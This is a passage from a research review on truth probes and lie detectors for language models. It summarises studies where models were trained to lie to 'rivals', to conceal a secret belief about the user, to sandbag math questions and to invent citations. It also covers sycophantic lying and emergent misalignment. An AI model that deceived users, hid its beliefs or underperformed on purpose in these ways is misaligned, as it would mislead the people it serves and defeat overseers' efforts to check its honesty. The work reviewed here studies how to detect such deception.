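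Across all pairs of domains, the Mahalanobis cosine accounted for 98% of the variation in transfer AUROC ($R^2 = 0.98$), compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine. Ordinary cosines near zero are common even between probes that transfer well, which weakens the argument that probes with nearly perpendicular directions won't transfer. Ying and colleagues cite work by Orgad's and Azizian's groups as finding that the truth directions for different tasks are nearly perpendicular.

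The 98% is less surprising than it looks, however, because the Mahalanobis cosine is the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data. If one probe was trained on the test domain and separates its true and false statements almost perfectly, another probe whose scores correlate strongly with the first's must separate them well too.

A developer also can't use the measure to predict how a probe will do on a subject without labelled examples, because computing it requires activations from that subject and a second probe trained on them. A developer who has the labels to train the second probe could use them to test the first one directly. The measure is still useful for explaining why a probe did or didn't work on a new subject.

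### What post-training changes

A probe trained on one version of a model may also have to work on another. Ying and colleagues trained probes on definitional, empirical, logical and fictional claims and tested them on sycophantic lies. The AUROC was 0.74 in the base versions of two Llama models, with 70 billion and 8 billion weights, and 0.62 and 0.59 respectively in the chat versions.

Post-training seems to make models represent sycophantic lies less like ordinary falsehoods. The researchers suggest that this may help explain why chatbots flatter more than base models do. The evidence is only a correlation so far, and in the Qwen models the same change appeared only when the researchers penalized large probe weights more heavily.

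Further training of a model doesn't always make existing probes less accurate. Liu and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B to judge whether answers were correct, then applied the probes they had built before that training. Accuracy rose from 69% to 75% for logistic regression and from 70% to 74% for the difference of means. But this training was specifically for separating correct answers from wrong ones, whereas ordinary post-training has many other goals.

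### What failure and success can prove

A probe can fail to transfer even when the model has a general truth direction. In the worked example with negation, $t_G$ separated true from false statements, both affirmative and negated, but a probe trained on affirmative ones still got the negated ones wrong. Both $t_G$ and $t_G + t_P$ separate true from false affirmative statements, so the training data didn't favor $t_G$. Similarly, a probe trained on geography can learn any mixture of a general direction and a geographical one, as long as the mixture separates true from false statements about geography.

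A probe's success on many subjects doesn't prove much about how it will do on a new one. Suppose a model has no general truth direction and instead represents truth in geography, medicine and law along three perpendicular directions of length 1. A probe that points along their sum gives every true statement in those subjects a score of 1 and every false one −1. The probe looks universal, but if truth in history has a fourth perpendicular direction, every statement about history scores 0.

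Ying and colleagues suggest that their general directions may be combinations of domain-specific ones, and activations have more than enough dimensions for such sums. They tested their joint probe on new examples, but only from domains it had been trained on. They recommend making the training data as varied as possible, and warn that the probe could still miss a new kind of deception.

A test that leaves whole domains out of training is a better guide. Liu and colleagues ran such a test and got about 70% on three unseen kinds of task. When they added examples from the test datasets to the training data, logistic regression rose from 69% to 79%, so roughly ten points depended on having seen the same datasets. Ying and colleagues ran a similar test of their probe for four kinds of truth, using sycophantic lies, and its AUROC was only 0.62 in the 70-billion-weight chat model.

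Such tests cover only the domains their designers included. Before relying on a probe for, say, tax law, a developer would have to label some of the model's claims about tax law and check the probe against them. If the probe fails, adding a few of those claims to its training data may be enough, since Liu and colleagues needed only about ten examples from each dataset.

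## Does a probe follow the truth or what the model believes?

A probe could be accurate on geography, medicine and tax law and still not measure truth. Researchers train probes on easy claims such as "Paris is in France". That claim is true, the model accepts it, most people believe it, and it is the expected answer to a question about Paris. A probe that had learned any one of these four properties would do equally well in training. Researchers can't tell which one it learned by adding more data of the same kind, because the four properties always occur together in that data. This is the identification problem, and solving it requires claims on which the properties differ.

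| Claim | True? | Does the model accept it when asked neutrally? | Is it a common opinion? | Does the prompt call for it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Paris is in France" | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| "Paris is in Peru" | No | No | No | No |
| "14 × 14 = 197", from a model that has miscalculated | No | Yes | No | No |
| "People use only 10% of their brains", shown to a well-informed model | No | No | Yes | No |
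| "The Earth is flat", from a model told to play a flat-earther | No | No | No | Yes |

The first two rows resemble ordinary training data. The model's own judgment differs from the other properties in the miscalculation, common opinion differs in the myth about brains, and what the prompt calls for differs in the flat-earther example.

### Wrong answers that the model endorses

Lu (2026), in *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, collected cases like the miscalculation. Four models with 7 to 14 billion weights answered each math problem or question about film actors eight times, drawing tokens at random. When a model gave both right and wrong answers to a question, Lu took one of each and asked the model, "Do you believe the answer above is correct?" In the paper's example, a model that answered 197 for 14 × 14 gave "Yes" a probability of 0.86. Lu kept a question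 only if this probability was at least 0.7 or at most 0.3 for both answers.

Truth and the model's judgment differ when the model endorses a wrong answer or rejects a right one. In these cases, a probe that follows truth should rank the right answers higher, while one that follows the model's judgment should rank the wrong ones higher. Lu trained difference-of-means probes on one subject, using only correctness labels, and tested them on these cases from the other subject. In all eight combinations of model and subject, the probes tended to rank the endorsed wrong answers higher, with AUROCs for correctness of 0.13 to 0.43. The probes read the activation at the end of the answer, before the model received the question about its belief, so its reply can't have affected them.

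A made-up example shows how correct labels can produce such a probe. Suppose correctness moves the first number of an activation up or down by 1, and the model's approval moves the second up or down by 2. If the model judged nearly all of the training answers correctly, a difference-of-means probe will point along (1, 2).

| Answer | Activation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Right, endorsed | (1, 2) | 5 |
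| Wrong, endorsed | (−1, 2) | 3 |
| Right, rejected | (1, −2) | −3 |
| Wrong, rejected | (−1, −2) | −5 |

The probe separates the usual cases in the first and last rows but ranks the two unusual ones in the wrong order. The arithmetic is the same as for negated statements, except that the model's approval takes the place of the word "not".

Balancing the training data solved the problem for negation. Lu tried something similar by giving the four kinds of answers equal weight, which should separate the effect of correctness from that of approval. The approval direction carried over between subjects, predicting the model's judgment with AUROCs of 0.57 to 0.93. But the correctness direction still predicted correctness worse than chance, with AUROCs of 0.17 to 0.44. This may be because correct answers also move activations along the approval direction, for example if the model is slightly surer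 of the correct answers it approves than of the incorrect ones. The pattern was similar on MMLU and TruthfulQA, and on math and films it remained after Lu controlled for the length and probability of the answers.

These cases are an unusual sample because they come only from questions on which a model's answers varied. Lu does not estimate how often models confidently misjudge their answers in ordinary use. A "Yes" may also reflect how fluent or familiar an answer looks. Nonlinear probes, or probes built for one subject, might do better. Still, the experiment shows that a probe trained on correctness labels doesn't necessarily follow correctness when the model's own judgment is wrong.

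### Whatever stands out most

Correctness labels at least exclude features that have nothing to do with truth. Burns and colleagues' Contrast-Consistent Search uses no labels and relies on the rule that the probabilities for "Yes" and "No" should add up to 1. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* proves that any yes-or-no feature of the questions can satisfy this rule.

This can be proved with a probe that tracks only whether the question has an even number of letters. The probe outputs 1 for the "Yes" text and 0 for the "No" text if the number is even, and the reverse if it is odd. The two outputs always add up to 1 and one of them is always 0, so both terms of the loss are zero, and even a perfect truth probe could not score better.

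This shows that such probes can exist, but not that training finds them. To test whether it does, the researchers gave Chinchilla-70B, a Google DeepMind model, film reviews followed by the label "positive" or "negative", and ended each prompt with "Banana" or "Shed", chosen at random. The probes' accuracy on the reviews fell to 50%. Many of the 50 probes, which differed only in their random starting weights, identified the added word every time.

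The next test replaced the random bananas with opinions, which do appear in real datasets. The prompt introduced Alice as an expert on reviews and said that she thought the review was positive or negative, chosen at random. The probes learned to predict Alice's opinion instead of the reviewer's. In a third test, the model had to identify the topic of a text. The prompt didn't give Alice's answer for that text, only earlier examples in which she answered wrongly whenever the topic was a company, because she disliked capitalism. Almost half of the probes then gave Alice's wrong answer on new texts about companies, although they did fairly well on other topics. Other unsupervised methods were less affected.

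The researchers acknowledge that in the second test, the probe may have detected only whether the label repeated the word after "Alice thinks it is". This simpler explanation can't account for the test with companies, where there was no such word to repeat. The researchers expect the problem to persist in better methods, because a model that can imitate many people probably represents many sets of beliefs, and each set can be as consistent as the model's own.

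Logistic regression with labels worked well in all of these experiments. But the labels record what people know about the reviews and topics, and there is no established procedure for finding out what a model knows.

### The answer that the situation calls for

Even with labels, once there is text before a claim, "true" can mean either what the model believes or what follows from that text. Suppose a prompt contains the false statement that New York is not in the northern hemisphere, followed by the claim that its shortest days come in December. The false statement should not affect a probe that tracks the model's own belief, but a probe that tracks what follows from the conversation should rate the December claim as less likely to be true. Schouten and colleagues devised an error score for each expectation, and no probe can satisfy both. The type of error their probes made depended on the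 layer, the model and the data, so the same probe may track belief more closely in one layer and the conversation more closely in another.

Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, studied the problem in a game with known answers. A prompt tells the model that an access flag is set to 0 or 1, and a user who claims to be an ally or a rival asks for the value. The model should tell an ally the truth and a rival the opposite. The answer it should give an ally is always the true value, so a probe trained only on conversations with allies gets the same labels whether it is meant to learn the true value or the answer the model should give.

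With rivals, the true value and the prescribed answer are always opposite, so a probe whose AUROC is $a$ for the true value must have an AUROC of $1-a$ for the prescribed answer. A low $a$ could therefore just mean that the probe follows the prescribed answer.

Jayabahu rewarded Gemma-2-9B for lying to rivals until it did so every time. In the final layer, a probe trained only on conversations with allies had an AUROC of 0.006 for the true value, averaged over three training runs. A probe trained on conversations with both allies and rivals scored 1.000 on the same activations, so the true value was still there. In the models where the allies-only probe gave reversed results, that kind of probe also scored 1.000 at some earlier layers. A researcher who saw only the 0.006 figure might conclude that the model had learned to hide the truth.

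A probe's good results on conversations with allies don't predict how well it will do on conversations with rivals. Jayabahu applied two probes to Llama-3.1-8B under the same prompt, and both were perfect on new conversations with allies. On the same conversations with rivals, one had an AUROC of 0.080 and the other 0.986.

The comparison between the two kinds of training isn't quite fair because the probe trained on both allies and rivals saw about twice as many examples. It also needed labelled lies, which a developer may not have if nobody has caught the model lying yet. The prompt also states the value, so the probe may be reading a stored copy of the prompt. In another version, the model had to work out the value by comparing the lengths of two queues. The probe performed at chance up to layer 16 and perfectly in later layers, so it was probably not reading a copy there. However, Jayabahu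 could not train a model to lie reliably in this version.

### Playing a character

In ordinary role-play, too, the prompt calls for answers that differ from the model's usual ones. For example, a model playing Charles Darwin in 1882 denies knowing about DNA. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) tests whether such a role changes what the model represents as true or only what it says.

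The researchers used 15 historical characters. For each, they collected false claims that the character would probably have believed, such as that light waves travel through an invisible "luminiferous aether", and false claims on matching topics that the character would have rejected. A probe that follows only truth should treat both lists alike, because every claim on them is false. The researchers set the probe's scale so that ordinary false statements averaged 0 and true ones averaged 1. After the model had made a claim, they also tested whether it stood by the claim when challenged and whether it would reason from the claim in a new question.

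| Training of Llama-3.3-70B | Rise in probe score | Stands by the claim | Reasons from the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 answers in character | 0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Character training | 0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| Emergent misalignment | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

The character training first teaches the model a worldview from a short written description, then trains it further on self-descriptions in character. Emergent misalignment is a side effect in which training on narrow bad material, here harmful medical advice, makes a model behave badly in general. The 0.28 in the emergent misalignment row covers only claims that deny atrocities or praise people who committed them, while the other two figures also cover milder and neutral claims.

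The model trained on 300 answers identified itself as the character 98% of the time, but it usually abandoned the character's false beliefs when challenged. Prompting it to play the character also had little effect on the probe's reading. On this evidence, a model can play Darwin while still representing his false beliefs as false, although some kinds of training change both the model's answers and its internal representation.

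The probe did not follow truth alone, however. When the model took on a character, through either prompting or training on answers, claims that the character would have believed rose in score relative to the matching false claims. The shift occurred for all 15 characters but was small, and the two sets of claims still had similar scores. After the training on answers, the claims that the character would have believed averaged 0.43, which implies about 0.38 before it, far above ordinary falsehoods. Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that the probe may partly measure how plausible a claim sounds. Its scores still had some relation to the model's behavior. Claims that scored one standard deviation above the average survived a challenge about 27% of the time, compared with 7% for those one standard deviation below.

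In that study, the model read the claims in a user's message rather than writing them itself, though the researchers report similar results with the claims in the model's own turn. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) had three models write false answers themselves while playing 15 characters, including a flat-earther, a medieval physician and a party member from Orwell's *1984*. They define a lie as an answer that contradicts the model's "default belief", the answer it gives consistently as an ordinary helpful assistant, so a model that faithfully plays a flat-earther counts as lying.

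At first, the true answers came from the ordinary assistant and the false ones from the characters. Most existing probes seemed to do well, but they could have done so by distinguishing the prompts. The researchers therefore placed both answers after the same character's prompt.

They also tested whether probes can distinguish true answers from answers that follow instructions. The prompt asks for the sum of 7 and 6 in square brackets. The right answer appears in round brackets and a wrong one in square brackets, so only the wrong answer follows the formatting instruction.

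| What the probe learned from (Llama-3.3-70B) | Different prompts | Same character's prompt | Truth against obedience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple true and false facts, in chat format | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.11 |
| Instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.86 | 0.44 | 0.17 |
| Answers to "Did you lie?" | 0.90 | 0.33 | 0.14 |
| True and false replies to the same prompt | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.03 |
| Simple facts, plus prompts that demand a false answer | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1.00 |

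These figures are AUROCs for telling true answers from false ones. The first four probes come from earlier work or closely follow it, and all four scored obedient wrong answers higher than disobedient right ones. Von Klinski and colleagues designed the fifth probe's training data to break the link between truth and obedience, so its perfect score in the last column is expected. Its 0.98 with the character's prompt is more impressive, because its training data included no such characters.

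Obedience can't fully explain the failures. In Gemma 4 31B, the "Did you lie?" probe was nearly perfect on the obedience test and two similar tests, but had an AUROC of 0.17 with the character's prompt. The researchers conclude that there are probably more confusions to find.

The experiment also can't show whether the fifth probe follows the truth or the model's default belief, because the researchers discarded every question that the ordinary assistant got wrong. On the remaining questions, the model's default belief matches the truth. Testing the probe on Lu's cases, where the model confidently endorses a wrong answer, would distinguish the two, but nobody seems to have done this.

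Role-play also makes it less clear what counts as a lie. In Ying and colleagues' expectation-inverted set, where a model pretends to be dishonest, a true statement counts as a lie even if the model believes it. A probe's failure on that set therefore doesn't show that it misreads the model's beliefs.

### Lies with a verified belief

To test a lie detector, researchers need models that really lie. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026), a study from the UK AI Security Institute, defines a lie as a false statement that the model believes to be false. A model trained to say the sky is green might be lying, but it might also have come to believe the claim or learned to repeat it as a reflex. The researchers examined seven families of models that others had trained to deceive or hide something, and found limited evidence that the models held the beliefs they supposedly lied about. This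 makes earlier results on such models hard to interpret, whether the detectors succeeded or failed.

The team trained 13 models of its own from two versions of Qwen, each with 27 billion weights. The models write out their reasoning before they answer. One of them secretly assumes that the user is a woman. When it translates "I went to the bakery" into French, it reasons that it needs the feminine form and writes "je suis allée". When the user asks whether it thinks they are male or female, it writes in its reasoning that it knows but should deny it, then says it has no information. Other models deliberately do badly on math questions in English, or invent citations in answers about AI safety.

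The researchers kept only responses whose reasoning clearly showed the hidden belief. The training examples had included such reasoning, so the models might have been only imitating it. The researchers therefore also looked for the belief in unfamiliar tasks. Of the models with a secret assumption about gender, one version of Qwen acted on it in 60% of new cases and the other in 78%. On 94% of new math questions, the models that do badly at math reasoned about doing so.

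The study compared four detectors:

- A judge, GPT-5.5 Pro, reads the model's reasoning and answer.
- A standard probe reads the activations during the answer, after training on instructions to be honest or deceptive.
- The Did-You-Lie probe reads the activation where the model answers "yes" or "no" to the question of whether it just lied.
- A classifier uses the log probabilities of "yes" and "no" on 50 unrelated questions that follow the answer.

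The researchers first tested the four detectors on lies that models were prompted to tell, in 31 open-weight models with 2 billion to 1 trillion weights. They used trivia questions that the models could answer correctly. All four tended to do better on more capable models. The table compares the detectors' balanced accuracy on prompted lies by the two Qwen models and on lies by the 13 models trained from them. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies a detector flags and the share of honest answers it doesn't flag, so guessing gives 0.50.

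| Median result | Balanced accuracy, prompted → trained lies | AUROC, prompted → trained lies |
|---|---|---|
| Standard probe | 0.85 → 0.52 | 0.91 → 0.75 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | 0.81 → 0.65 | 0.87 → 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 → 0.50 | 0.93 → 0.62 |

The standard probe's balanced accuracy is close to chance, but with an AUROC of 0.75 it still tended to rank lies above honest answers. Its low accuracy was partly due to its threshold. The researchers had set each detector's threshold to flag 1% of ordinary responses, which was evidently too strict for the trained models. For example, a detector that flagged 5% of lies and 1% of honest answers would have a balanced accuracy of 0.52.

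The standard probe and the unrelated questions were also close to chance when the original Qwen models were told in a prompt, rather than trained, to keep the secret about gender. These two methods therefore seem unable to detect this kind of lie, whether it comes from a prompt or from training. The Did-You-Lie probe had a balanced accuracy of 0.85 on the prompted models, so its drop on the trained models is more likely an effect of the training.

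The judge did best on the trained models, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82, but the test was biased in its favor. The judge reads the model's reasoning, and the researchers had selected responses in which the reasoning showed the belief. They could not fully avoid this bias, because checking that a model holds a hidden belief is itself a form of lie detection. Such a test would exclude any model whose belief left no detectable trace.

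The 13 models are also closely related, and they were trained to behave as a prompt would have made them behave. A model that learned to lie in some other way might be easier or harder to catch. Still, Cooney and colleagues conclude that current detectors can't justify, for example, 95% confidence that a model doesn't believe it has a certain goal, though a moderate signal could help in a wider audit. They also found an error in the threshold code behind a much-cited result for the standard probe. Correcting it lowered the share of deceptive responses the probe caught from at least 96% to 73%, at a false-alarm rate of 1%.

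### Detectors that read the transcript

Lie detectors that read text rather than activations can also transfer poorly. In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, a post on Anthropic's alignment blog, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) trained models from the Gemma 3 family to read a conversation and classify whether it contained a lie. Training raised their AUROC from 0.60 to 0.95 on the kinds of lies they had trained on. On other kinds, it stayed between 0.70 and 0.75, barely better than asking the same model without this training.

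Whether a detector worked on a new kind of lie depended on superficial similarity to the lies it was trained on. A detector trained on models that pretended they couldn't draw pictures out of text characters also worked on models that deliberately played chess badly, since both involve a claim of inability. Detectors trained on factual lies did not work on role-play. Training on more kinds of lies didn't help, although variety had helped Liu and colleagues' truth probes.

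The researchers first asked each question neutrally to record the model's belief, then applied pressure, for example by having the model represent a company. When GPT-5 reviewed the resulting labels with full information about each case, it changed about a quarter of them. In the sycophancy tests, many supposed lies were probably answers that varied at random. A detector trained on such labels can learn to recognize changed answers rather than deceit.

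Larger models needed no special training. Qwen3-235B had an AUROC of 0.98 to 0.99 when asked about the conversations. But some of the prompts openly told the model to lie, which makes the task easy for any detector that sees the whole conversation.

One group of cases may have contained no lies. Models learned from examples that a star marks the correct option, picked a wrong option because it had a star, and then justified the choice with plausible facts about the subject. Hopkins and colleagues labelled these justifications as lies but later suggested that the part of the model's processing that writes the explanation may have no access to what determined the choice. In that case, the model confabulates a reason rather than concealing the real one, and training on the label "lie" could not teach it to report the real one.

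### Lies, sincere errors and confabulations

Even if somebody solved the identification problem and built a perfect belief reader, it would not be a detector of false claims. It would show, always correctly, only whether a claim matches what the model believes. (The next section discusses what would make an internal state a belief.)

| The model writes | Its belief | The reader reports | The claim is |
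|---|---|---|---|
| Jeddah is the capital, to please a user | Riyadh is the capital | Conflict | False |
| Jeddah is the capital, sincerely | Jeddah is the capital | Match | False |
| Riyadh is the capital, to please a user | Jeddah is the capital | Conflict | True |
| The official was born on 3 March, as a guess | None | No belief | Probably false |

A probe that follows the model's beliefs would flag every lie but no sincere errors. It would also flag the third row, where the model says something true that it believes is false. This is the right behavior for checking whether the model is honest, but not for checking whether its answer about the capital of Saudi Arabia is correct.

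When a model confabulates, a probe could show only that the model has no belief about the answer. How strongly this suggests that the claim is false depends on the question. A guess at a birthday is almost always wrong, while a guess at a yes-or-no question is right about half the time. The probe would give the same result for a model trained to deny something by reflex, with no belief behind the denial.

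Existing probes are far from this ideal. Lu's results suggest that they share its main weakness, which is that they tend to pass wrong answers the model endorses. They also miss many lies in models whose beliefs researchers have checked, so they can't be relied on to catch lies, which is the ideal probe's main strength. Many probes may be reading whether an answer is the one the model is set to give in its present situation, which would fit most of these experiments. That answer matches the model's belief when the model is honest but conflicts with it when a prompt or training calls for a lie. Von Klinski and colleagues' fifth probe shows that better training data can make a probe less likely to confuse the two, at least in role-play.

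The detectors in earlier sections did best on confabulations, where the model had no relevant knowledge. But an ordinary truth probe puts every claim on a single scale from false to true. A score near 0.5 could mean that the model finds the claim and its opposite equally likely, that it has no belief about the matter, or that the probe can't read the claim. The Oxford group's sensors avoided a similar ambiguity by sending a status along with the value. A probe would need a similar second output, which developers could train separately on questions the model is known to have no answer to.

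## Does the model use the state that the probe reads?

A probe can extract information from a model's activations that does not affect what the model writes. In that case, it is doubtful that the probe reads a belief, even if its score matches the model's judgments.

Levinstein and Herrmann compare the probe to someone who forecasts stock prices by predicting the opposite of what his uncle says, because the uncle is always wrong. The forecasts are accurate and depend entirely on the uncle, but they aren't the uncle's beliefs, because the uncle buys stocks according to his own bad predictions. Similarly, a probe's training rewards any rule that turns activations into the right labels, whether or not the model follows that rule.

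In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2026) discuss a case where researchers could check whether the model used the state that the probe read. Li and others (2023) trained a language model on lists of moves in the board game Othello, such as "F5 D6 C3", without showing it the board or the rules. Probes on its activations classified each of the 64 squares as black, white or empty, with an error rate of 1.7%. But the model might not have represented the board at all. If its activations preserved just the list of moves, a probe that had learned the rules in its own training could have worked out the board from them.

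Li and others therefore edited the activations to represent a different board. The model's predictions changed to match the edited board, and included moves that were illegal in the actual game. The model was evidently using the board that the probes read.

### Four standards for a belief

To run the same test on truth, we have to decide what a belief should do inside a model. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) propose four standards that a representation can meet to varying degrees.

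| Standard | A belief-like representation should |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | be mostly right about claims that the model is in a position to know |
| Coherence | respect logic and probability, and stay the same when a sentence is reworded |
| Uniformity | be readable in the same way on every subject |
| Use | help determine the model's output in the way a belief would |

Probes easily meet the accuracy standard on simple facts. The standard requires true beliefs, not just reasonable ones, because truth is easier to check and would help explain why language models perform so well. It applies only to settled questions. Herrmann and Levinstein compare this to interpreting a stranger's language, where we start by assuming that the speaker is right about whether it is raining, but not about monetary policy. Lu's probes therefore don't fail this standard, even though they ranked wrong answers above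 right ones when the model endorsed the wrong ones. A probe that reads beliefs should rank the answers the model endorses higher, even when they are wrong.

Coherence is more demanding. Suppose a probe gives "Paris is in France" a probability of 0.9 and "Proust was a French author" 0.8. The rules of probability require the sentence joining them with "and" to get between 0.7 and 0.8. A probe that gave the joined sentence 0.95 would classify all three sentences correctly but still be incoherent.

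Current probes are only partly coherent. Probes trained on balanced data can handle both affirmative and negated statements, but Schouten and colleagues found that putting an unrelated sentence before a claim often changes the probe's score.

Training a probe to give coherent answers isn't enough to make it track truth either. Levinstein and Herrmann reimplemented Contrast-Consistent Search for LLaMA 30b, using simple statements and their negations. The probes reached a very low loss but were right only 50% to 57% of the time, and the method's scoring can't give an accuracy below 50%. In the last layer, the average output was 0.97 for affirmative statements and 0.04 for negated ones, so the probe had mostly learned to recognize the word "not".

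The method's outputs also can't serve as degrees of belief, because training pushes them toward 0 and 1, however unsure the model is. If a probe gives the two statements in a pair 0.6 and 0.4, the confidence term of the loss is 0.4², or 0.16. Changing the outputs to 0.99 and 0.01 lowers the term to 0.0001.

Herrmann and Levinstein saw weak evidence that current models lack uniformity, because Marks and Tegmark had found different truth directions for closely related statements. They count a truth direction that reverses between subjects as a failure, even though it still lies along the same line. By that rule, LLaMA-2-13B fails on comparisons of numbers, while the 70B model passes. Ying and colleagues' probes pass for different kinds of truth but fail for sycophantic lies.

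Herrmann and Levinstein treat uniformity as a practical requirement. A model could track truth in a different way for each subject, but then nobody could read its beliefs on a new subject. With better tools, researchers might not need a single direction, for example if they could predict which layer to read for each kind of sentence.

Whether the model uses the state is the hardest standard to test. For grammatical number, the expected effect is clear. If we edit the activation for "People" from plural to singular, "is" should become more probable than "are". For beliefs, Herrmann and Levinstein imagine asking a model whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple out into the rain. If we push its activation for "umbrellas help keep people dry" toward false and it switches to the newspaper, it was probably using that state. But the expected change depends on what the model is trying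 to do, because an honest model and a deceptive one would write different things even though both would do better with true beliefs.

### Would a text predictor need to track truth?

Some critics deny that language models could have beliefs. Bender and others (2021) called such a model a "stochastic parrot" that stitches together word sequences without reference to meaning. Shanahan (2022) argued that a model that only predicts likely words can't be sensitive to whether they are true. In his view, it may contain facts, but only in the sense that an encyclopedia does.

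Levinstein and Herrmann answer that this confuses a system's goal with the means of achieving it. An investor who cares only about profit still needs accurate beliefs about companies. Similarly, a system that represents which city is the capital of Saudi Arabia can better predict how a sentence about that capital ends.

They also give counterarguments. In some evolutionary models, organisms do better if they misperceive the payoffs of an interaction. In others, learning about the environment before acting brings no advantage over a fixed response. Whether text prediction favors accurate beliefs, or any beliefs, is therefore largely an empirical question.

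Predicting text also requires tracking more than truth. Truth helps with an encyclopedia article, but the writer's opinion is a better guide to the next word in a flat-earther's post. A good predictor would probably represent both, and a probe could find either. Post-training adds a different pressure, which Herrmann and Levinstein describe as making models better at telling users what they want to hear.

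The 2023 paper left open the objection that a state inside the model may correlate with truth without being *about* the world, in which case it can't be true or false in the way a belief can. Goldstein and Levinstein later addressed this objection using research on activations. Shai and others (2024) trained language-model-like networks to predict sequences produced by a process with hidden states. The networks' activations came to represent how probable each hidden state was, arranged in the geometric pattern that theory predicts. Evidently, a network can learn to track the hidden states of the process behind its data just by learning to predict that data. However, these sequences were artificial and came from a known process, whereas language models learn from web pages by millions of writers, many of whom are mistaken.

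Goldstein and Levinstein add that the "parrot" argument would wrongly imply that humans have no beliefs, since evolution selected humans for reproduction, not for truth. They also report evidence against a simple picture of models reasoning from beliefs. For example, other researchers found that the Othello model seems to choose its moves with thousands of narrow rules. They conclude that language models represent the world, but leave open whether the models have the stable dispositions to act that beliefs and desires also require.

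### Changing the state and watching the output

Even if a model tracks truth somewhere, a probe may be reading a different state. To test for use, researchers "steer" the model by changing an activation $x$ to

$$x' = x + \alpha\theta$$

where $\theta$ is the probe's direction and $\alpha$ sets the size and sign of the push. If the model uses what the probe reads, its output should change in a predictable way.

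Marks and Tegmark shifted the activations of LLaMA-2 models along the truth direction, which made the models treat false statements as true and true statements as false. Difference-of-means directions influenced the output more than those from logistic regression, although both kinds of probe classified statements about equally well. A probe's accuracy therefore doesn't show how much the model relies on the probe's direction.

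This is good evidence that the model uses the state, but only when it had to label statements as true or false. A model could compute whether a statement is true when asked, without using that information when it writes a biography.

In another 2023 paper, Li and others improved models' accuracy on TruthfulQA with Inference-Time Intervention, a method that steers activations toward truth directions while a model answers questions. TruthfulQA's questions cover common misconceptions, so a model may well have learned both the misconception and the correct answer. Steering could then make it more likely to give the correct one.

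Ying and colleagues also tested steering in their study of the truthfulness spectrum and found that domain-specific directions steered more effectively than general ones. The directions that most affect the answers therefore differ from the one that is easiest to read across subjects, so judging by uniformity and judging by use yield different candidates for the model's belief.

Weaker steering doesn't prove that the model ignores the general direction, though. If that direction is the sum of perpendicular directions for geography, medicine and law, as in the earlier example, a push of length 1 along it moves the activation only $1/\sqrt{3}$, or about 0.58, along the geography direction. The rest of the push is along the medicine and law directions, which don't affect the answer to a question about capitals.

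### Errors that steering did not correct

If a probe's direction controls whether the model answers correctly, pushing along it should turn some wrong answers into right ones. *Detection Without Correction*, from April 2026, tested this on seven models and 500 trivia questions from TriviaQA:

1. Have the model answer each question, always taking the most probable token.
2. Train a probe to separate right answers from wrong ones, and choose the layer where it works best.
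3. Take the difference between the average activations for right and wrong answers as the direction.
4. Add a multiple of it at the end of the prompt, in that one layer, and let the model answer again.
5. Count how many of the originally wrong answers become right.

The researchers tried pushes of one, two and three standard deviations in each direction.

| Model | Weights | Answers right before steering | Probe's AUROC | Errors corrected |
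|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 117 million | 13% | 0.68 | 0% |
| Pythia-160M | 160 million | 10% | 0.58 | 0% |
| Pythia-410M | 410 million | 21% | 0.67 | 0% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 1.4 billion | 33% | 0.73 | 0% |
| GPT-2 XL | 1.5 billion | 29% | 0.71 | 0% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 6.9 billion | 44% | 0.66 | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7 billion | 64% | 0.67 | 0% |

None of the pushes corrected any answers in any model. The researchers offer two possible explanations. The direction may accompany errors without helping to cause them, or one push at one token in one layer may be the wrong kind of intervention. Their experiment can't distinguish between the two.

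A result of exactly zero is suspicious, however. The accuracies imply about 2,400 wrong answers, so the six pushes amount to more than 14,000 attempts to correct one, and none worked. The researchers also found no corrections when the models drew tokens at random, although random draws alone should turn a few wrong answers into right ones. The steering may have ruined the text, or the scoring may have missed correct answers. The paper also reports a related result inconsistently. According to its text, output confidence beats the probe in AUROC by 0.157 for Pythia-6.9B and 0.087 for Qwen2.5-7B, but its table gives 0.101 and 0.081. Someone should repeat the experiment before anyone relies on the zero result.

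Even if the result holds up, the models may still use the state. If a model never learned an official's birthday, moving an activation toward "correct" can't supply the date and might only make the model more likely to guess. Strengthening the "known" direction had this effect in Ferrando and colleagues' experiments. Their model used the signal to choose between answering and declining, which a count of corrected answers doesn't measure.

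The flow meter has the same limitation. Forcing its test quantity $L$ back into the normal range would stop the warning without repairing the meter.

### Four signals in one conversation

If several signals all reflected a single belief, we would expect them to move together as a conversation goes on. Tran (2026), in *Not One Belief*, tested this with short factual questions. After the model's first answer, the user asks again, agrees, or says the answer is wrong and supplies either a false answer or the correct one. Tran measured four signals before and after this message:

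- the confidence that the model states when asked
- the likelihood of its answer, based on the average log probability per token
- the score of a linear probe, trained on the first answers and then left unchanged
- P(True), the probability the model gives to its answer being true

The table shows the average change in each signal for Qwen2.5-7B on 200 trivia questions.

| The user | Stated confidence | Likelihood | Probe | P(True) |
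|---|---|---|---|---|
| asks again | −0.10 | +0.14 | +0.15 | +0.01 |
| agrees | −0.10 | +0.14 | +0.15 | 0.00 |
| supplies a false answer | −0.17 | +0.02 | −0.03 | −0.26 |
| supplies the correct answer | −0.15 | +0.09 | +0.17 | 0.00 |

When the user supplied the correct answer, the model's accuracy rose from about 60% to 85%, but its stated confidence fell. When the user only asked again, the probe's score rose by 0.38 on questions the model kept getting wrong, while P(True) hardly changed. The probe's score also rose when the model switched to the correct answer and fell when it switched away from a correct one. The score seems to track whether the model is settled on its current answer rather than whether that answer is true.

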